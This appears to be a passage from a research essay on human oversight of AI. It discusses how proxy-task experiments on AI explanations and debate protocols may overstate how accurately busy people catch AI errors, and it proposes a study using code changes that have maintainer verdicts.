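People preferred one kind of explanation in the proxy task and the other in the actual task. Both kinds led to equal accuracy in the proxy task, so a designer would have had no reason to expect one to be better for catching errors. In the actual task, people overruled the AI's mistakes much more often with inductive explanations, even though most of them preferred and trusted the other kind. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

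The researchers suspect that attention explains the difference. People must study the explanation to predict the AI's answer, but they can judge a meal after only glancing at the recommendation. A smaller study supports this. When 11 people thought aloud while doing the actual task, eight preferred the inductive explanations, as most people had in the proxy task. Doing so may have made them think harder about the explanations.

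The same difference could affect experiments on debate. A participant whose only job is to judge a debate will probably read all of it, while a manager with 40 other messages to answer may approve after reading the first paragraph. If so, accuracy measured in experiments would be higher than accuracy in practice, even on equally difficult questions, and a protocol that requires a lot of reading might lose more of its advantage than a short one.

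The experiment is still only indirect evidence. Predicting an AI's answer and judging a meal are different skills, so the accuracies in the two columns are not comparable. The actual task also had different participants and higher pay. It was curated too, since each picture had a known fat content and nobody had to eat the meal or plan a diet. People with explanations scored 74% overall, about the same as the AI alone. They could have done about as well by accepting every answer, as could the participants in Recchia and colleagues' studies.

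No published study appears to have given the same judges the same oversight protocol on both curated questions and decisions drawn from ordinary work. Mahmud's comparison of planted and natural bugs kept the judges the same, but every design had a known status. METR's 2026 sample would be a good starting point, because many of its code changes have both a test result and a maintainer's verdict. Less skilled programmers could review these changes with the help of debate or open consultancy, and researchers could score each decision separately against the tests and the maintainers' verdicts. They would need at least two maintainers for every change to distinguish a judge's mistake from a disagreement between maintainers.
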